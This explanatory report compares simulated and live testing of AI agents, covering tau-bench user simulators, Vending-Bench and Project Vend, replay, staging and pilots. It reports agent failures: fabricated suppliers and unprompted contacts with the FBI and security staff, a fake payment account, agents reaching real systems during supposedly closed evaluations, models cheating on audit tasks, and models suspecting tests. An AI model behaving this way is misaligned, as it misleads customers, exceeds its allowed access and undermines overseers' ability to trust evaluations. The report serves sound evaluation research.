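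Two studies from 2026 directly compared simulated users with human users on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, was the same throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. That maximum is probably partly luck, since it is the highest of many results, but these simulators clearly tended to raise the success rate. With four models trained specially to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with the human participants. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions, so a simulated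 user that is harder for the agent is not necessarily more realistic.

The simulators made ambiguous requests easier for the agent to handle. They tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, while people often began with a message like "I need help with a return". Short messages made up 29% of human turns but only 1% of those GPT-4o simulated. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers were more likely to try another approach politely. In the running example, a simulated user might answer "the design team's review", while a real one might write "the usual one" and then stop replying for a while.

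Making a simulator more human in some respects can make it worse in others. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about people. Some features of its behaviour improved. But its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates moved further from the human ones.

*Lost in Simulation* covers 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and an agent based on GPT-4o. A task's level is the number of times the agent succeeded in five earlier runs with a simulated user. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated users, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

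Those averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. The first difference is partly an effect of selection, because a task that the agent normally solves one time in five will still produce five failures in a row about a third of the time. Selection explains less of the difference at the 60% level, although the three tasks at that level are a very small sample.

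Success also depended on who the users were. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. The choice of simulator also mattered: across all 115 retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

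A well-chosen simulator can come close to human results on one measure. The 165-task study grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap in success rates between users. The gap between GPT-4o as the user and human participants was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 between different groups of human participants. The gap was 17.2 points with GPT-5.1 as the user, so a newer model does not necessarily simulate users better.

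The automatic verifier was a poor guide to participants' judgments. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the verifier failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. If these shares apply to the 63.6% success rate, the verifier and participants would agree in about 53% of conversations, roughly the rate expected if their judgments were unrelated. Participants can be wrong too, since someone playing a role might not notice a mistaken database entry, but a developer who wants to predict how many users will be satisfied still needs to ask users.

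Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether tests with simulated users rank agents correctly. The 165-task study recommends that developers test many agents with simulated users, repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

### A shop in simulation and in an office

Running a small shop is one of the few tasks that researchers have given agents both in a simulation and in a real office. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders goods by e-mail and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula simulates the customers. It calculates each product's daily sales from a reference price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price, and adjusts them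 for the weekday, season, weather and choice of goods.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, reached $844.05. The model's results varied widely, as it increased its net worth in three runs but sold nothing in another. In its shortest run, it assumed an order had arrived when delivery was only expected, declared the business closed and eventually tried to contact the FBI.

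Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a real shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts over Slack, and it gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Petersson thinks the main reason for the difference between simulated and real results is that human customers could talk to the agent. This is plausible, because *Vending-Bench* simulates customers with a demand formula, so repeated runs could not have revealed the agent's weakness when customers ask for discounts.

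The simulation and the live trial differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the customers mattered. Backlund and Petersson did not test Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the office shop sold different goods. The live trial was also partly simulated, since the agent's e-mail tool could not send real messages and Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, played the wholesaler. The customers were not typical either, since many tried to make the agent misbehave.

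One kind of failure, an agent losing track of its situation, appeared in both settings. In the office, the agent invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist, claimed that it would deliver products in person and tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. This resembles the simulated run that ended with the FBI. The simulation was therefore better at showing that such a failure could happen over a long run than at predicting the agent's profit.

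Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which business improved and weeks with a loss became rare. By then, newer models ran the shop, their tools showed what each item had cost, and their instructions required them to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. The improvement cannot be credited to the models alone, so the two phases are not a live test of which model is better.

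A later café in Stockholm has the same problem. Petersson reports that it lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5. But Gemini ran the café during the unusual publicity of its opening, and GPT-5.5 took over afterwards.

Live experience can still improve a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that draws on real deployments and adds adversarial suppliers and delays. A developer who sees a failure in a live shop can recreate the situation in a simulation and measure how often each model makes the same mistake.

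### Ways to narrow the gap

Testers have several options between a fully simulated phone and an unrestricted live agent. One is a container, a packaged copy of a program that runs in isolation and can return to a known state. Another is a staging system, a copy of a company's applications for testing changes before release.

| Method | Dependencies it keeps | Main omissions | Main cost | What it puts at risk |
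|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in containers | the software's own permissions and side effects, and any links the tester sets up | other companies' hosted services, people | installing, filling and resetting applications | little, if the isolation works |
| Replay of recorded traffic | real histories and the effects present in the recording | answers to actions nobody took | removing private data, storing records | the privacy of people in the recording |
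| Test accounts on live services | current logins, rate limits, notifications and delays | ordinary colleagues, faults on demand | maintaining accounts, slow resets | stray messages, account bans, other customers |
| Fault injection in staging | links between the company's own applications, including a shared login | outside providers' failures, normal traffic | a second copy of the whole system | live data, if staging shares anything with it |
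| Limited supervised deployment | everything the pilot's tasks touch | rare events | staff time, few runs | real messages, money and trust |

Containers suit applications that a company can install itself. If the real calendar software sends invitations when a meeting moves, a copy running in a container can send them to test mailboxes. A calendar that exists only as another company's online service is harder to include. The isolation also needs testing. In 2026, developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems during evaluations the developers had believed were closed.

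Replay tests a new model on real users' conversations with an earlier one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI removed identifying details from such conversations, had the new model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. OpenAI made the predictions for GPT-5.4 without knowing the later results, and analysed three earlier releases in retrospect. According to the published summary, for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common in GPT-5.4 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

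This is some of the best evidence that a test before release can predict behaviour in use. But it concerns misbehaviour in responses, not whether an agent completes tasks across several services. Replay also gets harder once the new agent acts differently from the old one. If the old agent reserved a room and the new one asks a question first, the recording contains no answer, so the tester has to stop there or simulate the rest. OpenAI recommends targeted tests for severe risks that are rare in ordinary traffic.

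Petersson's team copies a live business at a chosen moment, with the agent's full history, and continues in simulation. After a live radio station run by Gemini played a song associated with Nazi marches, the team repeated the request 25 times for each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though zero out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The live incident had shown that the failure could happen, and the simulated copies gave an estimate of how often it happens in that situation.

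Test accounts keep the provider's current interface and its real delays. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses physical phones and live applications but still checks success with fixed rules. According to the report, emulators simplify the state of users' accounts and the business logic of real applications. A test account can also be too simple, for example if it has no old meetings or colleagues who reply, and testers cannot have the provider shut down its login service for an hour.

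A company could disable its shared login in a staging environment, check whether the agent tells the user through another channel, and then look for duplicate bookings once the service returns. But injected errors may lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. A comment under the LessWrong post about OpenAI's replay work lists tool errors as one trigger for such suspicion, but adds that this seems to happen in real use too.

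Making tests more realistic does not always change their results. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build test scenarios from. Their measure of how closely the tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly. Testers should therefore check whether a resource-intensive improvement affects the outcome before they apply it everywhere.

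Of these methods, only a supervised pilot includes real users with their own goals. In the running example, a person could approve each message and reservation before it takes effect. A rejected message should then count as a failure of the agent, even though it caused no harm. Approval also takes time, so the agent may miss a noon deadline that it would have met without supervision.

Pilots are usually too small to find rare failures. With 200 independent tasks and a success rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, which is precise enough for many decisions. But a failure that affects one task in 600 would not appear in 72% of such pilots. Outages are even harder to assess because they affect many tasks at once, so running 200 tasks in a week without an outage provides almost no information about them.

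Testers can combine a small live sample with a large simulated one to estimate an agent's live pass rate. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 1,000 simulated tasks, and testers repeat a random 100 of them live. The agent passes 84 of the 100 in simulation and 70 live, a difference of 14 points. Subtracting this from 80% gives an estimated live rate of 66%. The estimate is lower than the 70% measured live because it corrects for the 100 tasks being slightly easier than the rest.

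The corrected estimate is more precise than the live sample alone only if the simulated and live results agree on enough tasks. If 16 tasks pass only in simulation and 2 only live, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 4.6 for the live sample alone. If 26 pass only in simulation and 12 only live, the difference in pass rates is still 14 points, but the standard error rises to about 6, so the developer would get a better estimate by ignoring the thousand simulated runs.
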